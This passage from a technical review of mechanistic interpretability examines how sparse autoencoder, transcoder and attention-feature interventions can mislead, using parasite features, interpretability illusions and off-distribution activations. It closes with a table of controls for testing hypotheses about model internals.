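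In other cases, splitting reflects a real difference. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two "green" features that are both active when a model answers a question about the color of grass. Their top examples and promoted words look alike, but inhibiting the first changes the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the second has no effect. The second feature leads to features for writing colors as numerical codes. With it inhibited, the model gave the code for blue when asked for the code for green. Removing "green" can therefore mean two different interventions in this model, and a researcher who tried only one would reach the wrong conclusion on one of the prompts.

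Feature absorption is harder to spot because the affected feature seems to work but stays off on some inputs where it should be active. Suppose the direction (1, 0) represents "starts with S" and (0, 1) represents "the word *short*". The word *short* always starts with S, so its activation is always (1, 1). An SAE can represent this activation with one "short" feature along (0.71, 0.71) and leave the "starts with S" feature off. The reconstruction is still exact, and the sparsity penalty is lower than if both features were active.

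Shi and colleagues report that Chanin and colleagues found absorption in Gemma-2-2B. One feature was active on most words beginning with S but inactive on "short". On that word, ablating the "short" feature lowered the score for the correct first letter, relative to other letters, by more than 6, while no other feature had an effect above 0.5. Removing the "starts with S" direction from the "short" feature eliminated the effect. A researcher who ablated only the S feature would therefore find no effect on this word, even though the model still used the first-letter information. In a broader test on first letters, absorption occurred in up to about 35% of cases, and was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries.

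### Changes to neurons that a transcoder has replaced

An SAE leaves the base model's MLP layers in place, so a researcher can still change their neurons. A transcoder replaces those layers, so the neurons are no longer there to change. Suppose an MLP has two active neurons, each with a value of 1, which write (1, 1) and (1, −1). The layer's output is (2, 0), and a transcoder reproduces it with one feature that writes (1, 0) at strength 2. Switching off the second neuron changes the base model's output to (1, 1). The replacement model doesn't have that neuron, and changing the strength of its one active feature can't give (1, 1).

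Another feature might write the missing direction, but the researcher would still have to run the base model first to learn which output to imitate. The same is true of changing a neuron's weights or threshold.

The loss is smaller where features closely resemble neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski found many such features in late layers, but even these may not match neurons one to one. In Gemma 3 4B, one neuron had two equally well-aligned transcoder features, which responded at shifted values of the neuron, so setting one feature to zero would not be the same as switching off the neuron. In attribution graphs built with nine public transcoders, neuron-like features were rare in early layers, even among the most influential nodes, so neuron edits are hardest to translate into feature edits there.

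How much this matters depends on how useful neurons are as units. Marks and colleagues' figure of 1,500 neurons suggests that neurons are a poor choice, but their study also counts coordinates of the residual stream and of layer outputs as neurons. Ernst and colleagues cite more recent work that found circuits of neurons inside MLP layers that are about as sparse as SAE circuits. If a hypothesis concerns one of these neurons, the simplest solution is to restore the original MLP at that layer and keep transcoders elsewhere.

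### Comparison with learned subspaces and supervised dictionaries

Researchers can avoid several of these losses by choosing what to change without a sparse dictionary. In distributed alignment search (DAS), they name a variable in advance, such as the state in the Dallas example, and collect pairs of prompts on which it differs. They then train to find a subspace where replacing one prompt's activation with the other's changes the output as a change in the variable should. The table compares DAS with other ways of changing an activation x. Here x′ is the activation on a second prompt, P keeps only the part of a vector in the learned subspace, and u_old and u_new are vectors for two values of a labeled property.

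| Method | Change added to x | What the researcher must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Feature patching | (a′_j − a_j) d_j | A dictionary and a choice of features |
| Learned subspace | P(x′ − x) | A named variable and prompts that differ in it |
| Supervised dictionary | u_new − u_old | Prompts labeled by property |
| Whole-activation patching | x′ − x | A second prompt |

A learned subspace can include directions that an SAE leaves in its error, and its coordinates can be negative. This seems to help. In *MIB*, a benchmark of interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) found that DAS was best at locating causal variables and that SAE features did no better than neurons. In a follow-up competition, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), methods that used nonlinear maps improved substantially on these results, so some variables may not fit into a linear subspace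 either. But a subspace trained directly for the right output can produce that output through a path the model does not normally use.

Makelov and colleagues made a closer comparison on one well-studied task in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". For each value of a prompt property, such as which name comes first, they averaged the activations over prompts with that value and subtracted the overall average. The resulting vectors formed a supervised dictionary. They then used the dictionary to change one property in an activation, and checked whether the model gave the same next token as when they patched in the activation from a prompt that had the new value.

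To make the comparison fair, they let each SAE remove or add at most two features, chosen to bring the activation as close as possible to the target. Standard SAEs did markedly worse than the supervised dictionary, and those trained on general web text did worse still. Two newer designs, gated and TopK SAEs, were competitive when trained only on sentences from this task. These conditions were favorable, since the TopK SAEs had exactly three active features, matching the number of properties being varied. Still, the result shows that sparse features can express the right changes when the dictionary fits the task. Researchers usually have dictionaries trained on general text, which may do much worse.

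Steering comparisons don't separate whether a dictionary contains a suitable feature from whether researchers can find it. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) steered four language models toward simple topics. SAE features did worse than the logit lens, which takes a direction for every token from the model's output matrix. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this partly to incorrect labels on SAE features. Their method put SAEs at a further disadvantage by replacing the activation with the SAE's edited reconstruction, which omits the reconstruction error.

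A larger benchmark by Wu and colleagues, which Shi and colleagues review, rated steering on a scale from 0 to 2. SAE features scored 0.165, a simple difference between average activations scored 0.239, and prompting scored 0.894. When others later used supervision to label and select the features, SAE steering came close to a fine-tuned model but still scored below prompting. Much of the original gap therefore came from choosing the wrong features rather than from changes that features cannot express.

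One clear advantage of features is that nobody has to name the variable first. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on data where gender perfectly predicted profession. A person then looked through the features in the classifier's circuit and ablated those that seemed irrelevant to profession. This raised accuracy for the group it classified least accurately from 24.4% to 76.0%, without using any examples that separated gender from profession. DAS would have needed such examples to find the right subspace.

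### How much of the loss researchers can recover

Error nodes account for the effect of whatever the features miss, because patching the features and the error together gives exactly x′. They also show at which layer and token the missing part matters. Researchers can measure this part's effect by patching the features alone and then adding the error. If the features move a logit by 2 and both together move it by 5, most of the effect lies outside the features. But an error node isn't decomposed into interpretable parts, so these measurements don't reveal what the missing part represents.

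Larger dictionaries shrink the block slowly. For SAEs on one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted a curve that Shi and colleagues give as

unexplained variance = 0.186 + 2.708 × (number of features)^−0.317

This works out to about 31% for 16,000 features and 22% for a million. The curve never falls below 18.6% at any dictionary size, although that limit is an extrapolation and better training methods might get below it. Larger dictionaries also tend to have more splitting and absorption. In one large comparison of SAE designs, widening the dictionary increased absorption in every design except Matryoshka SAEs, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones.

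Using the same features better can also help. Engels and colleagues reduced the nonlinear error only slightly by searching for better feature strengths instead of relying on the encoder, but reduced it more by predicting it from the SAE outputs of earlier layers. Researchers can also choose what information the dictionary loses. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds a training penalty when simple linear predictors produce different outputs on the original and rebuilt activations. Researchers can give more weight to the tasks they care about, but they must name those tasks beforehand, which gives up some of the advantage over supervised methods.

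The best way to avoid overlooking inactive features is to compare contrasting prompts. Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing Michael Jordan with an invented name, "Michael Batkin", and looking at every feature active on at least one of the two prompts. This works only if the researcher thinks of the right contrast. They also suggest ablating active features and collecting the inactive ones that turn on, which needs no second prompt. For TopK SAEs, Li's margin graph, which tracks how close each inactive feature is to being selected, could help narrow that search.

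## Interventions on attention

Most of the experiments described so far hold attention patterns fixed, which excludes interventions that change which tokens the model attends to.

### The two parts of an attention head

At each token position, an attention head gives a weight to every position up to and including its own, then adds up information from those positions using the weights. For a position q that receives information and a position k that supplies it,

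score(q, k) = x_q · W_QK x_k

A(q, k) = exp(score(q, k)) / Σ_j exp(score(q, j))

output(q) = Σ_k A(q, k) W_OV x_k

Here x_q and x_k are the vectors that the head reads from the residual stream. The softmax in the second line turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, called the attention pattern. W_QK, known as the QK circuit, combines the head's query and key matrices and determines where information comes from. W_OV, the OV circuit, combines its value and output matrices and determines what the head copies.

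Freezing attention means recording the weights A and treating them as constants. The output is then a weighted sum of the vectors x_k with fixed weights, so doubling a feature at position k doubles its contribution to the head's output. Without freezing, changing the feature may also change the weights, by an amount that depends on everything else in the context. Ameisen and colleagues freeze attention to get linear edges, so their graphs include the OV circuits but omit the QK circuits.

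Freezing attention can hide a feature's effect. Suppose a head can attend to two earlier tokens, with scores of ln 3 and 0, which give weights of 0.75 and 0.25. It copies 4 units toward some output word from the first token and nothing from the second, so it contributes 0.75 × 4 = 3. Suppose also that one feature on the first token supplies the whole score of ln 3 but none of the copied content. Ablating this feature makes both weights 0.5, and the contribution falls to 2. With frozen attention, the contribution stays at 3, so the feature appears to have no effect. The feature also has no edge through this head in the attribution graph.

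More generally, if V_k = W_OV x_k is what the head copies from position k, and primes mark values after an intervention, then

change in output = Σ_k A(q, k) (V′_k − V_k) + Σ_k (A′(q, k) − A(q, k)) V′_k

Freezing attention keeps the first sum and drops the second. Because x_q enters only through the scores, features at the receiving token then can't affect the head's output unless the head attends to that token.

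Ameisen and colleagues also froze attention in their tests on the base model, so both the prediction and the test leave out the second sum. We can't tell whether that sum matters from how well the two agree, including the cosine similarity of about 0.8.

### Two prompts where attention does the important work

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". This is induction, in which a model finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and repeats what followed it. The attribution graph has strong edges from "Sally" features on the earlier token to features for saying "Sally" and to the output. The graph shows that the model copied the name, but not why it copied from that position.

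The missing reason for attending to "Sally" involves the second "Aunt", which is the receiving token. Freezing attention removes that token's influence on where the model attends. Suppressing the "Sally" features with attention frozen would lower the score for "Sally", as the graph predicts, but it would also do so if the model had attended to "Sally" merely because it was the most recent name. Ameisen and colleagues note that older methods had already explained induction in very small models, so their graph is arguably a step backward on this prompt.

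The second prompt is a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answers "B", and the graph traces this to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". The graph does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues then found three "correct answer" features that seem to be active on the right option, and interventions showed that they play a crucial role.

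They proposed that the model first copies "B" onto the 1945 token. The final token then attends to 1945 because of the "correct answer" features, picks up the "B", and uses it to find the letter itself. They labeled much of this as conjecture. Alternatively, the model might mark "B" and "1945" with a shared tag and use the tag to attend directly to the letter. A graph with frozen attention cannot distinguish these explanations, because they differ in why the model attends where it does.

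### Attributing attention to pairs of features

A few months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing QK circuits to the graphs. They use SAEs to write both vectors in a score as sums of features, each with a strength a and a direction d. Multiplying out the score gives

score(q, k) = Σ_i Σ_j a_i a_j (d_i · W_QK d_j) + terms with biases and errors

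Each term in the double sum pairs a feature i on the receiving token with a feature j on the supplying token. With 100 active features on each token, one score has 10,000 pairs, so researchers look at the largest. Errors also matter more than for a single activation, because they enter the score from both tokens. If features supply 80% of what a head reads from each token, the pairs account for only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the score.

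Researchers also need to know which heads carry a given edge. In a transcoder graph, two features may be several layers apart, and information can pass between them through any sequence of heads. If each layer has 32 heads and can also be skipped, three layers allow 33³ = 35,937 routes. Kamath and colleagues avoid this problem by placing SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so that an edge passes through at most one head. However, effects through the MLP layers are then no longer linear.

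For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads score "Sally" highly both because it is a name and because it is the name of an aunt or uncle. Earlier heads that link first names to a preceding title such as "Aunt" or "Mr." put the information about aunts and uncles on the "Sally" token.

To test this, Kamath and colleagues chose 3–10% of the model's heads and changed the "name of aunt/uncle" features on "Sally" only in those heads' QK circuits, so what the heads would copy from the token stayed the same. As they lowered the features' activations, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. This is direct evidence of an effect that an experiment with frozen attention would have missed.

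The same experiment is a rare comparison of frozen and free attention. When Kamath and colleagues froze the patterns of all the heads they were not steering, they needed fewer than half as many steered heads to get the same effect. They suspect that later heads normally compensate by attending to "Sally" when earlier ones stop. Freezing can therefore exaggerate an effect by preventing other heads from compensating, although it also hides the effects of features that work by redirecting attention. The comparison appears only in a footnote about one prompt, so it doesn't show how common or large this compensation is.

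For the multiple-choice question, Kamath and colleagues used the method to find that certain heads tend to attend to tokens with "correct answer" features, and more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. They tested this by suppressing these features on option B and adding them to A or C, and report that the results support the mechanism. They could not fully explain how the "correct answer" features arise, because error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens.

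The choice of attention head can be part of the computation. When asked whether a banana is yellow, the model says "Yes", and when asked whether it is red, it says "No". In both graphs, the features behind the answer receive input from broadly similar features on "banana", but through different heads. One set of heads attends to "banana" when the color fits, and another set when it doesn't. Kamath and colleagues suppressed a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the input that these heads use for their queries. Attention shifted from the first set to the second, and the answer changed to "No", even with moderate steering.

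*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) looks for the relevant directions without starting from an SAE, by splitting the space in which queries and keys interact into a few interpretable subspaces. In large language models, this method found subspaces for categories of meaning and for binding, the kind of tagging that might link "B" to "1945". Such subspaces could help test the second explanation of the multiple-choice answer even where a dictionary has no feature for the tag.

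### Sparse replacements for attention layers

Attributing the scores of individual heads can mislead if one attention behavior is spread over several heads and each head takes part in several behaviors. Researchers call this attention superposition. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues found evidence for it with multitoken transcoders, whose features read at one token and write at others. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same reconstruction error.

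Multitoken transcoders reuse the base model's attention patterns, so they can show where information goes but not why. SAEs trained on attention outputs have the same limitation. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reconstruct attention patterns from matching pairs of query and key features. With one direction per feature on each side, they struggled to match the patterns accurately with a reasonably small number of features. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the accuracy they achieved, and adding more features didn't help.

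Another approach replaces the whole attention layer. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) do this with Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention). A Lorsa layer has thousands of heads that each write along a single direction, and only the most active heads contribute at a given token. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 32,000 Lorsa heads replace the 32 original heads of each layer, with 128 active per token. A head's activation is the sum over tokens of its attention weight times the value it reads there, so researchers can see which tokens produced it.

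For example, three Lorsa heads carry information about the first number in "36+62=". One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to last digits from 4 to 6, and the third to last digits from 6 to 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. About a quarter of the units He and colleagues found were spread over several of the original heads.

Lorsa's QK circuits are less simple than its outputs. Performance dropped when He and colleagues reduced the number of query and key dimensions, so they kept the original number and made groups of heads share query and key weights. Training also compares only the layer's output with the original, not the attention pattern. If "Sally" appears twice in a text and both tokens hold the same content, attending to either one gives the same output. A Lorsa layer can therefore match the original output while attending to a different token, or attend to the same token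 for a different reason. As with transcoders, Lorsa's explanation of an attention pattern is a hypothesis about the base model.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, combined Lorsa with transcoders to replace the attention and MLP layers in Leela Chess Zero, where each of the 64 tokens is a square of the board. Both replacements have 16,384 features per layer, of which 30 are active per square. In every layer, the average length of the reconstruction error was below 30% of the output's, and the features explained more than 60% of the variance. Lorsa did worst in the middle layers. Explained variance is the more informative figure here. It ignores the part of the output that is the same everywhere, which is why the two figures can differ this much.

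In the main case study, White can give checkmate by moving the queen to h7, a square that White's bishop on d3 also controls. Three Lorsa features seem to carry the bishop's control from d3 to h7. When Lin and colleagues blocked attention between these squares in all three features, the features became much weaker at h7, but the probability of the checkmate fell only from 28.75% to 23.35%. Setting the features to the negative of their original strength lowered the probability to 0.7%.

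Lin and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because several layers carry similar information. That is plausible, but blocking attention would also have a small effect if this route mattered little. The second result has the usual weakness of experiments with negative steering strengths. After steering a feature, Lin and colleagues let the rest of the chess model run normally, so the effects they measure can include changes in later attention patterns, which they do not separate from other effects.

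An equivalent now exists for language models. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, April 2026) announced a tool for Qwen3-1.7B that builds graphs from transcoders and Lorsa features. For each Lorsa feature, the tool lists the query and key features that contribute most to its attention. The announcement shows a graph for the Dallas prompt but reports no interventions, so it doesn't establish whether these contributions predict the effects of interventions on Qwen.

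### Which attention hypotheses can be tested

Researchers can now test several kinds of claims about attention in the base model if they have a feature or direction for the relevant property.

| Hypothesis | Test | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A head carries a feature's content to another token | Change the feature with attention frozen | Later changes in attention are left out |
| A feature makes certain heads attend to a token | Change the feature only in those heads' query or key inputs | Other heads may compensate |
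| A feature affects the output by redirecting attention | Make the same change with attention frozen and free, and compare | The difference combines the responses of all heads |
| A Lorsa feature attends for the same reason as the base model | Make matching changes in both models and compare where they attend | One Lorsa feature may correspond to several original heads |

Explaining a complete attention pattern is harder, because each attention weight depends on the scores of all the tokens. Adding 5 to every score leaves the weights unchanged, so a large contribution has no effect if every score receives it. A head may also attend to one token mainly because some feature lowers the score of another. Kamath and colleagues can see such negative contributions, but have to look for them by hand.

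Chains of attention steps are also difficult to trace. In induction, one head's output helps determine where a later head attends. Kamath and colleagues traced both steps on the "Aunt Sally" prompt, but He and colleagues failed in early attempts to find Lorsa heads that work together this way.

Some influences on attention cannot be tested by changing features. Many language models rotate queries and keys according to their positions in the text, so attention scores depend partly on information that is not in the residual stream. For example, if a text mentions two aunts, the model may repeat the more recent name because it is closer. Ablating features for aunts or names would not test that explanation. A researcher would have to change the positions in the base model, and a dictionary of residual-stream features cannot express that intervention.

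## When a successful intervention does not confirm the hypothesis

If a hypothesis about features is right, the matching intervention should change the base model's output in the predicted way. For example, replacing Texas features with California features should change the output from "Austin" to "Sacramento", and it did. But this success supports the hypothesis only if the intervention would probably have failed if the hypothesis were false. An edit can succeed even when the hypothesis is false, by opening a route to the output that the model doesn't normally use.

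### Two unrelated directions that act as one

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how this can happen when researchers patch a single direction v of length one. If x is the activation on the current prompt and x′ the activation on another, the patch gives

x + ((x′ − x) · v) v

The output changes as predicted only if the two prompts differ along v and later layers respond to v. These two properties can come from different parts of v. One part may be disconnected, meaning it tracks the concept but does not affect later layers. Another may be dormant, meaning it could change the output but has the same value on every prompt. Patching along either part alone does not change the output. Patching along their sum can, because the difference in the disconnected part then also shifts the activation along the dormant part.

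Their smallest example turns an input t into three hidden values, (t, 0, t), and outputs twice the second value plus the third, which equals t. The third value carries the signal, the first is disconnected, and the second is dormant. Patching from input 5 into input 1 along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Replacing the third value with 5 would give the same output, but this patch left the third value unchanged.

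Makelov and colleagues then looked for this effect in GPT-2 small, on the earlier task of predicting that John gave the book to Mary. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to train two directions that should each represent which name comes first. One was inside an MLP layer that earlier work had found to play little part in the task, and the other was in the residual stream.

| What they patched | Loss of preference for the right name | Answers changed |
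|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer's neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing the activations of every neuron in the MLP layer slightly increased the preference for the right answer, but replacing them along just one direction nearly halved it. That is hard to explain if the layer normally passes on the order of the names. The layer's 3,072 neurons write to only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space are disconnected, meaning they have no effect on the layer's output.

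### Is it an illusion?

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects to calling such directions illusory. It points out that a network's activations need not be perpendicular to the directions that later layers ignore, so even a faithful direction can have a disconnected part.

Their example is the same small network, in which the third hidden value carries the signal, so (0, 0, 1) is the correct direction. Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The test that rejected the MLP direction would therefore reject the correct direction too.

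This calculation depends on leaving the remainder at its shortened length. The same formulas give 2.6 for the misleading direction. If the remainder is rescaled to length one, both directions give 5. So in this network the test can't tell the two directions apart, because it either fails both or passes both.

The two groups also disagree about the evidence from GPT-2. The intervention changed 4.2% of answers, which Wu and colleagues consider a failure to find anything, since the model gets 91.6% of the prompts right. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a job, so a component matters if intervening on it removes half of the preference, even if that alone rarely changes the answer. The comparison with the whole layer seems the stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on how large an effect must be to count.

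Much of the dispute is about what the researcher claims. Pushing the MLP direction does make the wrong name more likely, but the patch alone doesn't establish the separate claim that GPT-2 uses that direction to represent the order of names.

### Parasite features

*Parasite Features*, from November 2026, argues that the problem doesn't require a disconnected direction. It begins with an absurd hypothesis, that the gender of a sentence's subject decides whether the verb is singular or plural. On this hypothesis, a model should continue "The man next to the counter" with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" with "are". The argument goes as follows:

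1. Take an ordinary language model in which some direction determines whether the verb is "is" or "are".
2. Add a neuron that records the subject's gender and has no outgoing connections. The model behaves exactly as before.
3. Define a new variable that combines the gender neuron with the verb direction.
4. Patch this variable from the "woman" sentence into the "man" sentence. The sentences differ in gender, so the patch moves the activation, and part of that movement is along the verb direction. The model now says "are".

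The hypothesis passes the test although gender has no effect on the verb.

A small numerical example shows how much freedom the trick needs. Each activation is a pair (gender, verb), with "man" at (−1, −1) and "woman" at (1, −1). A negative second number produces "is", and a positive one produces "are". Patching from "woman" into "man" along the direction halfway between the two axes moves "man" to (0, 0), exactly on the border between "is" and "are". A map that can also stretch the space can add the full gender difference of 2 to both coordinates, which gives (1, 1) and produces "are".

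An intervention can succeed in a real model without confirming the hypothesis, even with no extra neuron. The paper proves that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs into groups by the concept, another steers the output, and members of each group differ little enough along the separating direction. For example, suppose the two groups differ by at least 2 along the separating direction, while members of the same group differ by at most 0.2. Suppose also that a shift of more than 4 along the steering direction always changes the output, and a shift of less than 1 never does. Any map that multiplies differences by a factor between 2 and 5 then passes every test, because patches between groups always change the output and patches within a group never do. This holds even though the two directions may be perpendicular and unrelated.

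### Gendered verbs and a carried one

The researchers tested this on real models with a slightly more flexible version of DAS, which rotates the activation as usual and then applies a linear map to two of the rotated coordinates. In Pythia-1B, this made the subject's gender control the number of the verb, and rotation alone worked less well. This particular result would not mislead anyone, because the unmodified model outputs "is" after both "man" and "woman".

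Their second case is more worrying, because the hypothesis is reasonable. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of two-digit additions right, and it might do so with a variable that records whether to carry a one. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 needs a carry, and 18 + 11 = 29 does not. Patching the variable from the second sum into the first should therefore produce 81. Earlier work on the *MIB* benchmark had failed to find such a variable with rotations. The more flexible map found one that passed the test, but three further experiments suggest that it is a parasite:

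- The inputs separated along one direction of the two-dimensional space, and the outputs changed along a perpendicular one. For genuine agreement between subject and verb, the two directions could be aligned.
- Removing the two-dimensional space lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random two-dimensional spaces left it at 99.12% on average.
- The same method could use the carry to raise or lower the answer by any whole number from 1 to 9, with a success rate of at least 96.6%. Carrying a one gives no reason to change an answer by 3.

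The third result is the most damaging, because it means that researchers can infer very little about carrying from successfully changing the answer by 10. The ablation is weaker evidence, since other parts of a model can make up for what they remove. Llama may still store a carry variable in a form that a linear map cannot find.

A parasite can use two directions that are both active in normal operation, unlike the directions that Makelov and colleagues describe. Later layers may read the direction for the subject's gender to choose between "he" and "she", and they certainly read the direction for verb number. Removing disconnected parts would therefore not expose the parasite. The parasite is misleading because the model doesn't use one direction to set the other.

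### Does this apply to SAE and transcoder features?

DAS trains a direction to change the output in a chosen way, so it will find a parasite if that is the easiest solution. SAEs and transcoders learn their features without a target behavior, and nothing in their training rewards a link between gender and verb number. *Parasite Features* suggests that an SAE might still merge a separating direction and a steering direction into one feature, much as in feature absorption, but reports no experiment on this. A merger seems most likely when two properties usually appear together in text.

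Researchers can also select for a target behavior by trying many supernodes, layer ranges and intervention strengths, then reporting the combination that changes the output most. This search is far less flexible than training a map, but it introduces a similar bias.

By design, a transcoder feature reads one direction and writes another. Researchers usually label the feature by the texts that activate it, which depend on what it reads, but intervening on it in the base model changes only what it writes. Suppose a feature activates on text about Texas and writes a direction that makes the model more likely to output "Austin". Adding that direction will have this effect even if the base model's own MLP layer never writes it in response to Texas.

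### Maps that can match anything

The more freedom a test allows, therefore, the less a success supports the hypothesis. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (July 2025) examines the extreme case, in which the maps between a network's activations and the variables of a simpler algorithm can be arbitrarily complicated. Any network that solves a task then matches any algorithm for that task.

The proof assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text, and that every layer keeps enough information to identify the input. It also assumes that each layer has an activation that produces each possible output, and that the algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers in order. Under these assumptions, a complicated enough map can compute the input from the activation, carry out the algorithm's step, and return an activation that leads to the required output. The map then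 performs the computation that the test attributes to the network.

Experiments with the name task support this. Nonlinear maps reached 100% agreement with a simple algorithm even in untrained Pythia models with random weights. Linear maps came close to full agreement only in a fully trained model that could do the task. Restricting the maps makes the test informative again, but a linear map will miss anything that a network stores in a nonlinear form. There is no accepted rule for how much complexity to allow. The proof guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that training on limited data will find it or that it will work on new inputs.

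Ordinary feature interventions are much more constrained, because the dictionary fixes each feature's direction before anyone proposes a hypothesis. The proof therefore gives no reason to expect that every hypothesis about SAE features would pass.

### The wrong cause

Even with simple maps, badly chosen inputs can hide a mistake. The LessWrong post *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* gives an example with two inputs. The first input sets a middle variable, which sets the output, and the second input affects neither. Suppose the inputs are always equal, so only (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur.

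The claim that the second input sets the middle variable is false, because it predicts an output of 0 on the input (1, 0) without an intervention, and the real output is 1. Yet every intervention on the middle variable gives the result the claim predicts. For example, setting the variable to 1 on the input (0, 0) should produce an output of 1, and it does. The false claim therefore meets the condition for causal abstraction.

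One commenter proposed adding the condition that the inputs must be equal. The post's author replied that this would correct the predictions but not the explanation. The reply is persuasive for anyone who wants to know the mechanism. Setting the middle variable by hand, like switching on a Texas feature, tests its effect on the output but not what normally sets it.

### States the model never enters

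An intervention can also succeed by putting the model in a state that no text would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that this is common. Suppose natural activations fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle even though both original points lie on it. They prove that swapping coordinates between points can produce a point outside any shape except a box aligned with the axes.

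They also measured three methods on real models: adding the difference between two average activations, replacing an activation with an SAE's reconstruction, and a version of DAS. In each case, the changed activations differed more from natural ones than natural ones did from each other, and this was true of the SAE's reconstructions even when no feature had been changed.

An intervention that pushes activations outside their natural range is harmless if later layers ignore the difference or respond as they would to a natural activation. Grant and colleagues built a small network to show a case where it is not harmless. The network has three ReLU units and answers "A" if any of them is active. Inputs of class A activate the first or second unit, and inputs of class B activate none. Adding the difference between the class averages makes the network answer "A" for both examples of class B,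 as hoped. But for one of them, the only active unit is the third, which no natural input of either class activates. When the researchers moved the activation back into the range of class A, the effect disappeared.

Testing an edit in only one context can miss side effects. In an extended version of this network, the same edit gives the expected answer in one context but switches the output to a third answer, "C", in another. Without the edit, the second context does not produce "C".

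Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by training DAS to keep changed activations close to the average of natural activations with the intended values. In a Llama-based model, this brought the activations closer to natural ones without lowering the success rate, as long as the extra training term had a small weight. But they have no reliable way to tell which departures from natural activations are harmful. This matters in practice for feature interventions because, they note, some published experiments multiplied features by up to 15.

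### Failed interventions are ambiguous too

A hypothesis can be true even when its prediction fails. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) points out that removing one cause at a time misses redundant causes. Effects also don't always carry along a causal chain. Suppose A sets B to A's value, and C is on whenever B is at least 1. Lowering A from 2 to 1 leaves C on, even though it lowers B and lowering B to 0 would switch C off.

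Removing several suspected causes together and testing each link separately both help to distinguish these cases from a mistaken graph.

### The replacement model as a model organism

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (October 2026) compares replacement models to model organisms. Researchers who use either one assume that the substitute is similar to the original, which the paper describes as seldom tested. Matching output is weak evidence of similarity, since the readable parts of the substitute may still correspond to nothing in the base model.

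Testing on the base model partly solves this problem, because if the transcoder misrepresented the computation, the effects it predicted would tend not to appear. The test is still not fully independent, because the features being changed came from the transcoder.

The evidence in the Dallas case is stronger than the "Sacramento" result alone, because Lindsey and colleagues also found that suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features. The swap that produced "Sacramento" tests what the Texas features do, and the suppression experiment adds a test of what activates them.

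### Controls

These works suggest several controls, each of which rules out a different explanation for a successful intervention.

| Control | What it rules out | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Test what activates a feature separately from what it changes | A label that fits only one side of the feature | Two sides that both fit the label but that the base model doesn't connect |
| Change an earlier step and measure the direction that the feature writes | A direction that the supposed cause doesn't affect | An effect that reaches the direction by another route |
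| Remove the feature and measure performance on the task | A direction that can steer the output but that the model doesn't need | A needed feature can look unnecessary if other parts compensate |
| Use new inputs that separate properties which coincided before | A correlated property mistaken for the cause, or a direction fitted to a few prompts | A parasite that reads a real property of the new inputs |
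| Make changes of the same size along random directions | An effect that any disturbance of that size would have | Any direction that steers the output, whatever normally sets it |
| Try the same method on a false hypothesis or an untrained model | A method that is flexible enough to confirm almost anything | A chance success of a stricter method |
| Compare the changed activations with natural ones | An effect that depends on states outside the normal range | A parasite that moves the activation to a state that other inputs produce |

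For a transcoder feature, the first two controls can use the base model's own MLP layer. The researcher finds prompts on which the feature is active and measures how far the layer's real output moves along the direction that the feature writes. In the man and woman example, the corresponding check is enough to expose the parasite, because the verb coordinate is −1 for both sentences. If the output does move, the researcher then changes only what the feature reads and checks whether the layer's output changes accordingly.

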